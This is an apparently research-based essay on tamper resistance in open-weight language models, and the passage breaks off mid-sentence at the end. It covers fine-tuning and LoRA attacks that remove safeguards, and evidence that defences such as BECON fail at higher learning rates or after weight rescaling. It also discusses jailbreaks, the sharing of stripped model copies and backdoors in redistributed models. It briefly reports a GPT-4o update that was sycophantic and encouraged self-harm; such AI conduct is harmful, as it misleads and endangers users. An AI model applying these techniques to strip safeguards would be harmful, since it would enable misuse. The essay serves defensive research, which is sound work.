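# Tamper resistance in open-weight AI models: whether it reduces access to dangerous capabilities, and how to measure what an attack costs

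## Open weights, safeguards and tampering

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers (billions of them in current models) that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and others have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Most come with safeguards, such as training to refuse requests for help with weapons, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Such retraining is the main form of tampering, which is any change to a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) that brings out behaviour its developer tried to prevent. Some developers of open-weight models try to build in tamper resistance, which is greater the more effort it takes to restore the unwanted behaviour or knowledge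 while keeping the model useful.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a tamper-resistant defence can only make harmful retraining more difficult. They also think it is unclear whether developers can make it difficult enough to matter.

### What a release gives away

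The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, ranks ways of releasing a model by how much access they give. The most restricted models can be used only inside the company. Next come chat applications, programming interfaces (APIs) through which software sends requests to the model, and services that let customers fine-tune a model without having its weights. Releases with downloadable weights give more access, and those that also include the training data and code give the most. Most downloadable models are not released this fully, so "open-weight" describes them better than "open source".

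A company that serves its model through an API keeps the weights on its own machines, so it can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, and patch or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found the new one excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A hosting site can delete its copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but copies on private disks and other sites remain. Shipping a content filter with the weights does not help much either, because users can leave it switched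 off, so the safeguards that matter most are those built into the weights.

The same freedom is the reason to release weights. People can adapt a model to a language that its developer neglected, run it on their own computers without sending private data to anyone, or study its internals. Advanced open-weight models are also only several months behind the best closed ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so a capability that worries the developer of a closed model will probably appear in a downloadable one fairly soon.

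### Fine-tuning, steps and low-rank adapters

A language model is first pretrained to predict text, one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time, over an enormous collection of documents. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this phase. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on a much smaller dataset. The training program takes a batch of examples, measures how badly the model predicted their tokens, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in those directions. Each such update is called a step.

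Researchers usually report the size of an attack in steps, but steps vary in size. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of models trained without hazardous biology text, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used attack steps of 16 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or about 33,000 tokens a step. A pretraining step for the same models covered 4.2 million tokens. The longest attacks ran for roughly 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which is a lot of fine-tuning by the standards of the field but only about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens used in pretraining.

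Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory: the program has to store not only the weights but also several further numbers for each one while it trains. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from an AI company, it usually requires about ten times as many processors as running the same model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, and train two thin matrices beside it, B (d by r) and A (r by k). The adapted matrix is

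W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where α is a constant and the rank r is small. Training then adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size found in GPT-3, a rank of 4 means about 98,000 trained numbers in place of 151 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model, and afterwards the user can add the product into W and have an ordinary model again. On the whole of GPT-3 the method cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The adapter itself, at that rank, was a file of 35 megabytes, small enough to email in a few pieces.

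How well an attack using LoRA adapters works compared with full fine-tuning depends on what the model has to learn. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but falls behind when the data exceed the adapter's capacity. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews experiments on Llama-2-7B in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning at both instruction following and continued pretraining, while rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction following. Removing a habit seems similar to instruction tuning, while teaching an unfamiliar subject seems closer to continued pretraining, so a safeguard test that used only small adapters could make a model seem more resistant than it is. O'Brien and colleagues tested both LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks.

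### Where a safeguard can sit

Suppose a developer wants a model that gives no help with beekeeping. There are three places to intervene.

Refusal training comes after pretraining. The developer collects questions about hives, pairs them with refusals, and trains the model to produce those refusals. Whatever the model learned about bees during pretraining may still be there, since the procedure doesn't aim to remove it.

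Unlearning is also applied after pretraining, but it targets the knowledge itself. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) train the model so that its internal activations depart from normal on text about the unwanted subject, while keeping the model close to its original state on harmless text. Applied to the beekeeping model, this would disrupt its processing of a passage on swarming but not of one on cattle. Li and colleagues proposed the method for closed models because a company that offers fine-tuning through an API can repeat the unlearning before serving the result, in case a customer's fine-tuning has restored the knowledge. When the weights are public, the developer can't repeat the unlearning after an attacker fine-tunes their own copy.

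Pretraining data filtering is the earliest safeguard. The developer removes the beekeeping manuals and forum threads from the training text, so the model never trains on them. Casper and colleagues consider this promising because models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Filtering is also the hardest safeguard to revise, since a developer who filtered badly may have to retrain the model from scratch. Li and colleagues had already objected that a user can add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning.

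### Refusing, resisting and not knowing

Discussions of these safeguards often run together three claims that need different evidence.

To test whether a model refuses questions about hives, someone asks it such questions and counts the refusals. The count describes the model as released and doesn't show how it would respond after an afternoon of fine-tuning.

The claim that a model cannot easily be made to comply is about how much an attack requires, and the only direct way to test it is to attack the model and record what the attack took. A model that knows a lot about beekeeping could satisfy the claim if its developer had found a way to make its refusals hard to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to do this by training a model against simulated attacks. Even a model that knows nothing about bees could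 fail the test, if there were so little to learn that an attacker could teach it in a few training steps.

The claim that a model does not know something is about what its weights contain, and it is the hardest to establish because a model can fail to answer for several reasons. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", proposes a strict and definite standard for comparison: the model that the developer would have obtained by training on everything except the text in question. That model might still have learned some of the same facts from other text, such as from novels that bees sting. Training a model to refuse or to give some other answer does not aim to reproduce it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, grades methods on a scale from suppressing an output, through weakening the internal representation behind it, to true forgetting.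 It puts most gradient-based methods on the lowest level and treats true forgetting in large models as an open problem.

The term "erased" can be misleading for open-weight models. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back without a change to the weights. Unlearned models pass that test, although the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of what they lost. The definition is reasonable for a model behind an API, but it leaves out changes to the weights, which are the main attack on an open-weight model. For example, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning might restore "erased" knowledge of beekeeping.

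A model can also lack knowledge without refusing to answer. A filtered model with no refusal training will attempt a question about hives and get it wrong. A researcher who scored only willingness to answer would mark it as unsafe, and one who gave it a quiz would mark it as safe. Both measurements would be accurate, but only the quiz tests what the model knows.

### The usual threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's access, goals and resources. The one Tamirisa and colleagues use is close to standard. The attacker has the weights and can modify them in any way, but has limited computing, such as enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. The limit is set well below what pretraining requires, because an attacker with that much computing could train their own model without safeguards. For the same reason, no safeguard can make misusing a model take more computing than training a replacement.

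Safeguards and attacks both also have to leave the model useful. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could get perfect resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, so they score a safeguard on the general ability it preserves as well as on the attacks it survives. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar condition to attacks. It counts tampering as successful if the model complies with more harmful requests and largely keeps its general abilities. In the main comparison, this means losing no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, some attacks produced models that looked very harmful on the compliance measure but were too badly damaged to be of much practical help. Hossain and colleagues concede that real attackers may not always need the general abilities.

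Some tampering is accidental. A company with no interest in beekeeping might fine-tune the beekeeping model on garden-centre catalogues and find that its refusals have weakened. Hossain and colleagues include harmless fine-tuning among their attacks for this reason. An attack budget, such as a limit of 500 steps, also counts only computing. An attacker still has to find or write suitable training text, know how to run the training, and allow for attempts that fail.

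### WMDP-Bio, a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Researchers need a test to find out whether an attack has restored a model's dangerous knowledge, but a public test that asked directly how to make a biological weapon would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) to avoid this problem. Its four-option multiple-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and test knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of hazardous knowledge. In the beekeeping example, such a test would ask about bee anatomy and flowering seasons but not hive management. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop. The first version had 4,157 questions, and later versions have 3,668.

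WMDP-Bio, the biology part, has 1,273 questions and has become the usual measure in research on tamper resistance. Random guessing scores 25%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 78% and 86% for the four current open-weight models it compares.

The stand-in rests on the assumption that a model without the neighbouring knowledge will lack the hazardous knowledge too. Li and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a sign that a model could not help much with misuse, but they do not treat a high score as evidence that it could, since the model may be unable to put the facts together into a working sequence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer uses the chemistry part, likewise cautions that success on forced-choice questions does not establish operational capability. Low scores also need careful interpretation. *Artificial intelligence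 and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a reduced score does not demonstrate complete or robust removal of a capability, and robustness is the main concern for a model that anyone can retrain.

WMDP-Bio is also a flawed test because many of its questions can be guessed from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and that three language models given the options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. They removed the 405 questions that all three models got right, nearly a third of the test, and kept the other 868 as a more robust version. They also made a 1,076-question version that never presents the options together and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own.

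The defect matters more for tampering than for ordinary testing. If an attack taught a model only to prefer long answers, its score would rise from 25% to 46%, which would look like recovered knowledge. The model that O'Brien and colleagues trained without any safeguard scored 53% on the full test. It got 73% of the guessable questions right and 43% of the rest, so much of its apparent knowledge of biology may have been skill at multiple choice.

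## The argument that a higher tampering cost reduces access

A developer who can't make tampering impossible can still try to make it expensive enough to deter some of the people who would misuse the model. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) set out the usual version of this argument. It argued that the ordinary restrictions on a model stop working once its weights are public. Meta, for example, gave the weights of its Llama model only to applicants who accepted its terms, and copies soon appeared on BitTorrent. Export controls on chips make it harder to train a large model but not to adapt an existing one, and licences do little to stop people who ignore them. Henderson and colleagues therefore wanted a last layer of defence in the weights themselves, strong enough that an adversary "would rather start from scratch" than fine-tune the released model.

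They defined success by comparison with a model whose weights are random. Suppose an attacker has n examples of a harmful task. The released model's data advantage is

data advantage = (best score from the released weights) − (best score from random weights)

where the attacker trains on the same n examples both times and keeps the best result from a search over training settings. The safeguard succeeds completely if the advantage is zero or negative. An attacker with plenty of data could teach the task even to a random model, so in that case the advantage that matters is the computing the released model saves on the way to a given score. Henderson and colleagues also hoped to raise the talent that an attack requires, but gave no measure of it.

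They trained BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to identify people's professions from short biographies while resisting attempts to train it to identify their gender. The training program repeatedly simulated a short fine-tuning attack, then adjusted the weights to make such an attack less successful. When the simulated attacks ran for 16 steps, real attacks of up to 1,000 steps did little better than attacks starting from random weights, even after the attacker tried 50 combinations of settings. A simpler method, which removed information about gender without simulating attacks, made no difference once the attacker fine-tuned the model.

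*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) expresses the attacker's budget as a number of training steps. The developer sets a maximum acceptable level of harmfulness. A model has strong resistance if no amount of training takes it past that level, and weak resistance if getting past it takes more steps than the budget allows. Nobody has shown strong resistance in a useful language model, so the argument about access in practice concerns weak resistance.

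### Five premises

To get from "tampering costs more" to "fewer people have access", the argument needs five premises:

1. Some of the people who would misuse the model have small budgets.
2. Tampering with this model is their cheapest way to get the help they want.
3. The safeguard raises the cost of tampering above their budgets.
4. Nobody who pays for the tampering shares the result.
5. The cost stays high for long enough to matter.

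Most experiments on tamper resistance measure how much fine-tuning a safeguard withstands. The results help establish how much the safeguard raises the cost of tampering, but not how much would-be attackers can spend, where else they could get help, or whether someone else would tamper with the model for them.

### The price of access

A simple model puts the premises together. Someone who wants the unsafeguarded model's help can tamper with the model, get a copy that someone else has tampered with, or use a substitute, meaning another route to the same help such as a different model or a web search. They will take the cheapest:

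price of access = min(tampering cost, price of a tampered copy, price of the cheapest substitute)

If a safeguard raises the resources needed for access (money, time and effort) from P₀ to P₁, it keeps out people whose budgets are at least P₀ but less than P₁. Anyone with less than P₀ already lacked access, and anyone with P₁ or more still has it.

The numbers in this example are invented. A thousand people want a model's help with something harmful. Of these, 400 would spend up to $50, 300 up to $500, 200 up to $5,000, 90 up to $50,000, and 10 up to $500,000. Without a safeguard, tampering costs $100.

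| Situation | Tampering cost | Tampered copy | Cheapest substitute | Price of access | People with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $100 | none | $20,000 | $100 | 600 |
| Safeguard raises the cost a hundredfold | $10,000 | none | $20,000 | $10,000 | 100 |
| Same safeguard, one free copy | $10,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $0 | 1,000 |
| Same safeguard, copy hard to find and check | $10,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | 300 |
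| Same safeguard, cheap substitute | $10,000 | none | $300 | $300 | 600 |
| Safeguard raises the cost ten-thousandfold | $1,000,000 | none | $20,000 | $20,000 | 100 |

The hundredfold increase in cost keeps out 500 people, which would be a large success. One free tampered copy then gives all 1,000 people access, including the 400 who could not have afforded to tamper with the original unprotected model. The safeguard did not cause those 400 to gain access, since a free tampered copy of the unprotected model would have let them in too, but it no longer keeps anyone out.

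A fixed budget is a simplification, because a cost can hinder someone who is able to pay it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, model this for an AI assistant behind an API. They write the expected yearly damage as

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to put in, and p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after time t. Without safeguards, a person making Q requests a day gets through r requests in r/Q days. With safeguards, getting equally far takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards over those r requests. A person with 60 days to spare who loses 20 of them to evasion has only 40 left for the project, so the safeguard reduces the chance of success without pricing that person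 out.

### Small budgets, and whether a safeguard exceeds them

People who might misuse a model surely differ in what they can spend. Clymer and colleagues build their argument around a "novice", whom they define as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four groups: ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply) and other ready-made tools; skilled developers, who can fine-tune with LoRA on a single machine; professional teams, who can do full fine-tuning; and well-resourced actors, with means comparable to the original developer's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, but describes highly motivated users as a continuing concern.

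It is much less clear how many would-be misusers would pay one price but not a higher one. Clymer and colleagues propose surveying experts to estimate the distribution of willingness to pay, and they describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The distribution also depends on the harm. Someone who wants abusive text needs only the model, so a modest cost might deter them. If the harm requires a laboratory, anyone who can afford the laboratory can probably also afford some fine-tuning.

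A safeguard's effect on access also depends on the model's size. Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise, so the risk from tampering with these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Ordinary users already lack the means to attack such a model themselves. A safeguard therefore makes much difference only if it deters professional teams.

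The evidence that safeguards raise the cost above anyone's budget is mixed at best. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a recent defence called BECON against fine-tuning on harmful instructions. BECON made the attacks less effective across a range of settings, but the model became more harmful when the attacker trained for 20 passes through the data or used a higher learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The paper concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. Training for more passes takes more computing, but raising the learning rate requires only the trial runs needed to find a good value. To that extent, the barrier is skill and patience more than money. Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes.

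### One payment, many users

The premise that nobody shares the modified model is probably the weakest of the five. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, which anyone can copy as easily as the original, so only one person has to do the tampering. Tse and colleagues consider the interaction between their four groups more important than any group alone, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish a version that ordinary users download.

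Other ways of evading a safeguard take repeated effort. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) studies image generators that resist misusing protected pictures. An attacker can "purify" a picture to remove its protection, but has to do so for every picture and loses some quality each time. Jailbreaking a model behind an API also takes repeated effort, because the company can ban accounts and patch the weaknesses it finds. In the notation of Clymer and colleagues, E(r) keeps growing with the number of requests. For someone who has fine-tuned an open-weight model, E is the same after ten thousand requests as after one. For someone who downloads the fine-tuned model, E is only the time taken to find it.

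It also takes very few people to supply a copy. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that 200 people are able to remove a safeguard and that each independently has a 1% chance of publishing the result. The probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. They don't need bad intentions, since some people just dislike refusals. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* identifies another motive, which is that people will want to undo a safeguard if it gets in the way of harmless fine-tuning. A developer could therefore raise the tampering cost and also increase the number of people willing to tamper. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with the safeguards removed.

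Defenders of tamper resistance can reply that a copy is rarely completely free. A novice has to find one, tell whether it works, and trust whoever made it. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass through many hands, any of which could insert a backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input). Someone planning a crime has reason to worry about backdoors and few good ways to check for them. Hosts can also delete copies, which deters casual users. In the invented example, if finding and checking a copy costs $1,000, the safeguard still keeps out 300 people.

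This reply has some merit, but it depends on hosts enforcing their policies well, which is difficult. Casper and colleagues say that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that violate their policies. Tse and colleagues say that restrictions on a model's use do not reliably carry over when someone uploads a modified version.

The premise that nobody shares a tampered model is probably more plausible for hazardous knowledge that a developer removed or filtered out than for refusals, although a single shared copy would still make it false. Many people want a model that never refuses, so someone will usually make one, and a popular copy will attract users who can vouch for it. Far fewer people have any reason to restore a narrow body of hazardous knowledge, and publishing the result might attract unwelcome attention.

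### How long the cost stays up

A safeguard on open weights is strongest on the day of release, because the developer cannot improve it afterwards, while attackers can keep working on it. Computing also gets cheaper, and a researcher may publish a better attack. Clymer and colleagues simulate a comparable event for a model behind an API, the appearance of a "universal jailbreak" that makes it easy to turn any refused request into one the model answers. With their illustrative numbers, risk starts to rise at once but takes three months to cross the acceptable threshold, because people need time to carry out their projects. The developer has promised to respond within one month, restricting access if necessary, so the risk stays below the threshold.

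With an open-weight model, risk would rise as it does in that story, but it would then stay at its new level. Clymer and colleagues also have their hypothetical developer buy jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls low enough for a novice, and patch the weakness they exploit. Buying a tampered copy of an open-weight model would not help, because the seller would still have a copy.

Even temporary tamper resistance could be worthwhile if it lasts until other defences are in place. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how defenders can use early access to a capable model, for example to find and patch weaknesses in systems before attackers have the same tools. Özcan and colleagues want stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would obstruct some biological attacks whatever model the attacker used.

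Tamper resistance may reduce access for only a short time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that open models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If a developer protects a leading open model, a rival model without the same protection may catch up within a similar period. The capabilities then become easier to access, whether or not anyone has broken the safeguard.

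Holding back the weights is a more dependable way to gain time. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.AI offered wider access through an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The company kept all its usual controls during those stages. After release, tamper resistance can add only the time it takes someone to break the safeguard and share the result.

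### Users who are not trying to tamper

None of these objections applies to accidental tampering, where a company weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data. The company won't look for a tampered copy or a substitute with weaker safeguards, so it doesn't matter how easily it could get one. A safeguard that withstands ordinary fine-tuning therefore protects the company's customers even if a determined attacker could remove it in an afternoon.

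This benefit is not evidence of reduced access, however, because a safeguard might survive training on sales conversations and fail immediately against training on harmful requests. A model also doesn't have to remain easy to fine-tune to deter an attacker, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* treats that property, which it calls trainability, as optional. A company that fine-tunes for legitimate reasons needs trainability, since otherwise the safeguard would survive only by making the model hard to adapt.

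### Substitutes and the ceiling

The remaining premise, that tampering with this model is the cheapest route, is often false even for someone set on using this model. Tamirisa and colleagues designed their defence to resist fine-tuning, not jailbreak prompts, so a user who finds a working prompt can avoid the tampering cost. If the model lacks the knowledge, the user may be able to paste in a document that contains it.

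Attackers can also avoid a safeguard that is expensive to remove by using another model. Henderson and colleagues recognised this problem with restricted access, since malicious actors can switch to an equally capable model if one is openly available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) generalises the point as marginal risk, the misuse risk that an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. It found weak evidence of marginal risk for several of the kinds of misuse it surveyed, but predicted that the risk would change as models and defences develop.

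Developers now reason about releases in this way. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with three open-weight models that were already available, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It also uses a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 trained to comply with every request, as an upper estimate of what an adversary could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Thinking Machines released its Inkling models after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It did not think matching existing capabilities was sufficient by itself, and also asked whether Inkling would make harmful capabilities easier to use. That is the right question under the price model, because an equally capable substitute that is much more awkward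 to use has a higher price.

If a model has good substitutes, releasing it without a durable safeguard adds little risk, so adding the safeguard removes little risk too. Each developer can then cite the others' models as a reason not to add one. Tse and colleagues caution that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even when each increase looks acceptable. Tamper resistance would help most in a model clearly more capable than the other open ones, or if the developers of all the comparable models adopted it.

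Substitutes also limit how much resistance is worth having, because once tampering costs more than the cheapest substitute, raising its cost further does not change the price of access. In the last row of the invented example, raising the tampering cost from $10,000 to $1,000,000 keeps out no one else, because a substitute is available for $20,000 and no one has a budget between $10,000 and $20,000.

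If no suitable substitute exists, an attacker can make one, so the ceiling is at most the cost of training a similar model. Henderson and colleagues built this limit into their definition by comparing the released weights with random ones. An attacker could also train the new model on the protected model's outputs instead of starting from raw text. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* excludes this attack on the grounds that no defence in the weights could withstand it, even in principle.

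The ceiling may be far below what the developer spent. An attacker interested in one harmful task could teach it to a smaller or older model instead of reproducing a general-purpose one. In an extreme case from the gender experiment by Henderson and colleagues, a model with random weights learned to identify gender from the original biographies with over 90% accuracy after only ten examples, presumably because the pronouns revealed it. Training from scratch took so little data that starting from a pretrained model offered almost no advantage for a safeguard to remove. The researchers had to replace the pronouns with "they" and "their" before they could test a safeguard.

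## What theory can and cannot guarantee about the cost

An experiment can show that a safeguard withstood the attacks somebody tried, but the next attacker may try something else. Casper and colleagues report that even unlearning and fine-tuning methods designed to resist tampering have consistently failed within dozens of steps. They add that developers who train models against simulated attacks have used only a narrow class of attacks. A theorem could set a minimum cost for every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has tried. The proof might start from the information in the model, assuming that a model with no information about a hazardous subject must take a long time to learn it. Or it might start from the training process, if a developer can arrange the weights to make training slow.

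### Recovery time

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define recovery time as the first step at which the model's loss on the attacker's data falls to a chosen threshold. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the right answers. In symbols,

τ = min { t : E[loss(θₜ)] ≤ ε }

where θₜ stands for the weights after t steps and ε is the threshold. E is an average over the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. If the loss never gets down to ε, the recovery time is infinite.

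Recovery time depends on the attack as well as the model. An attack is defined by which weights the attacker trains, the learning rate (how large the steps are), how the program picks examples, and the optimiser (the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recovers after 5,000 steps at one learning rate, 400 at another and 60 at a third. A developer can truthfully report 5,000 steps for the first attack, but a guarantee that covers all three can be no higher than 60, because an attacker can use the fastest. The guarantee must also hold for attacks that nobody has tried yet, if they belong to the family it covers.

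Recovery time, like any count of steps, leaves out failed attempts and data collection. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also start counting only after the attacker has made any preparatory changes to the weights, so that work needs a separate estimate.

### Zero information and fast recovery

The mutual information between two things is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. If someone flips a fair coin and writes down the result, the flip and the note share one bit of information, because reading the note settles a question with two equally likely answers. The note shares no information with a flip of a second coin.

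For pretraining data filtering, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the hazardous documents and the trained weights, where the documents are treated as a random draw from a larger supply. If the developer removes all of them and nothing else in training depends on them, the weights come out the same whichever documents were drawn, so the mutual information is exactly zero. Even with zero mutual information, the model may still have learned a good deal about the subject from harmless text.

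For unlearning, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the correct answers and the model's internal representation of the questions. If it is zero, nobody can predict the answers from the representation any better than from how common each answer is. This is a much stricter condition than a low quiz score, which might only mean that the last part of the model has stopped using information the representation still contains.

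Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove that neither condition guarantees slow recovery. Any minimum recovery time that depends only on mutual information and applies to every model can be at most one step when the mutual information is zero. Such a guarantee is worthless, since any model that has not already recovered needs at least one step.

The proof uses a model with a single weight, a. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the model's output is a × X, and the correct answer Y is simply X. The developer releases the model with a = 0. Its output is then 0 for both inputs, so it carries no information about the answer. The loss is half the squared error:

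loss(a) = ½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²

because X² is always 1. At a = 0 the loss is ½ and its slope is a − 1 = −1. Gradient descent, the basic training method, subtracts the step size times the slope. With a step size of 1,

new a = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

and the output now equals X. The loss is zero after one step.

The same model also illustrates filtering. Suppose it has a second weight that handles a useful task, and the developer trains that weight on harmless data and leaves a at its starting value of zero. The released weights then do not depend on the hazardous data, but the attack still takes only one step and does not reduce performance on the useful task.

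The example is contrived because the input is already the answer, so the model only has to learn to copy it to the output, and the step size is exactly right. A real filtered model might take far longer to learn, but proving that it will requires assuming something beyond the absence of information, presumably about what else the model has learned and how quickly it can put that to a new use.

Information can also be present without speeding up recovery. In another one-weight model from the same paper, the weight is itself the prediction and starts at zero. Suppose it trains at a learning rate of 0.5 on nine harmless examples labeled 0 and one harmful example labeled +1 or −1. The harmful example moves the weight halfway to its label, and each harmless example after it halves the weight again. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at ±0.5. If it comes first, the weight ends at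 about ±0.001. The sign reveals the label in both cases, so the mutual information is the same. An attacker who then fine-tunes the model on the harmful example at a learning rate of 0.1 needs 12 steps to reach a loss of 0.01 if the example came last, and 19 if it came first. A model never trained on the example also takes 19 steps, so in this case filtering it out slows the attacker no more than putting it first.

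Rosati, Carbo and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Pythia-160M, a small language model, by moving a fixed block of training on one task to different points in a longer run. Recovery tended to be faster when the block came later. They did not measure mutual information here, so the result supports only the part of the argument about order.

### Same outputs, different learning speeds

How fast a model learns depends on how its outputs would respond to small changes in the weights, and two models with identical outputs can differ in this. For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, and output a × b × X. If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always zero, but one gradient descent step of size 1 moves a to 1 and solves the task. If both weights are zero, the output is also always zero, but changing either weight alone has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never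 changes the weights. No test of the outputs could distinguish these two models. The second is still hardly secure, because an attacker could turn it into the first by setting b to 1 by hand.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues built a less extreme version on top of Pythia-160M. They froze the language model and added a small component to sort news stories into four categories. The component's trainable part started at zero, so at release it contained no information about the categories. They made versions that differed only in a fixed scale factor s, which had no effect on the released outputs. Reaching 70% accuracy took a median of 1 step at s = 1, 51 steps at s = 0.05 and 306 steps at s = 0.02. At s = 0.015, no run reached 70% within 500 steps.

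Training at scale s with learning rate η is exactly equivalent to training at scale 1 with learning rate ηs². At s = 0.02, an attacker can therefore restore one-step recovery by raising the learning rate by a factor of 2,500. A developer who tested these versions at a single learning rate might mistake the last ones for highly resistant models.

Ordinary language models have a similar freedom. In attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others, two sets of weights affect the result only through their product. Doubling one set and halving the other leaves every output unchanged but changes how far a training step moves the model. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tried this on BERT-Tiny after an unlearning procedure had removed its ability to distinguish two categories of news. The model took 280 steps to recover before its attention weights were rescaled and 25 afterward,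 with the same data and the same choice of learning rates, though they ran this comparison only once. In another comparison, the unlearned model took 252 steps on average over three runs, while a pretrained model that had never had the news training took 75. Missing information therefore can't fully explain the slow recovery, which is a clearer sign that the arrangement of the weights matters. The two models weren't perfectly matched, since the untaught one was also much worse at the other two categories. A similar rescaling also let one of the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues almost catch up with its unfiltered counterpart on the training questions.

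These rescalings limit any guarantee based on a property that they leave unchanged, such as the model's outputs or its mutual information with the hazardous material. The guarantee has to hold for the fastest-learning rescaled version of the weights that an attacker can reach. It could still be useful if every version learned slowly, but someone would have to prove that they all do.

### Slowing training by raising curvature

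In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study the second approach, convergence-rate control. It changes a model's weights so that further training takes more steps, ideally without changing the model's outputs.

The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights. Gradient descent moves downhill, and the length of each step is the learning rate times the slope. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes. In a narrow valley with steep sides, a long step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up the other side. The attacker therefore has to use a small learning rate, which makes progress along the gently sloping valley floor slow.

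For example, suppose the loss is ½(cx² + y²), which has curvature c across the valley and 1 along it. With a learning rate of 1/c, x reaches zero in one step, but each step only multiplies y by 1 − 1/c. Getting y down to 1% of its starting value takes 44 steps when c is 10 and 4,603 when c is 1,000.

For more general losses, let L be an upper limit on how quickly the slope can change. It is at least as large as the greatest curvature. The standard learning rate for gradient descent is 1/L, and rates above 2/L typically make it diverge. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues use two classical results for the number of steps k:

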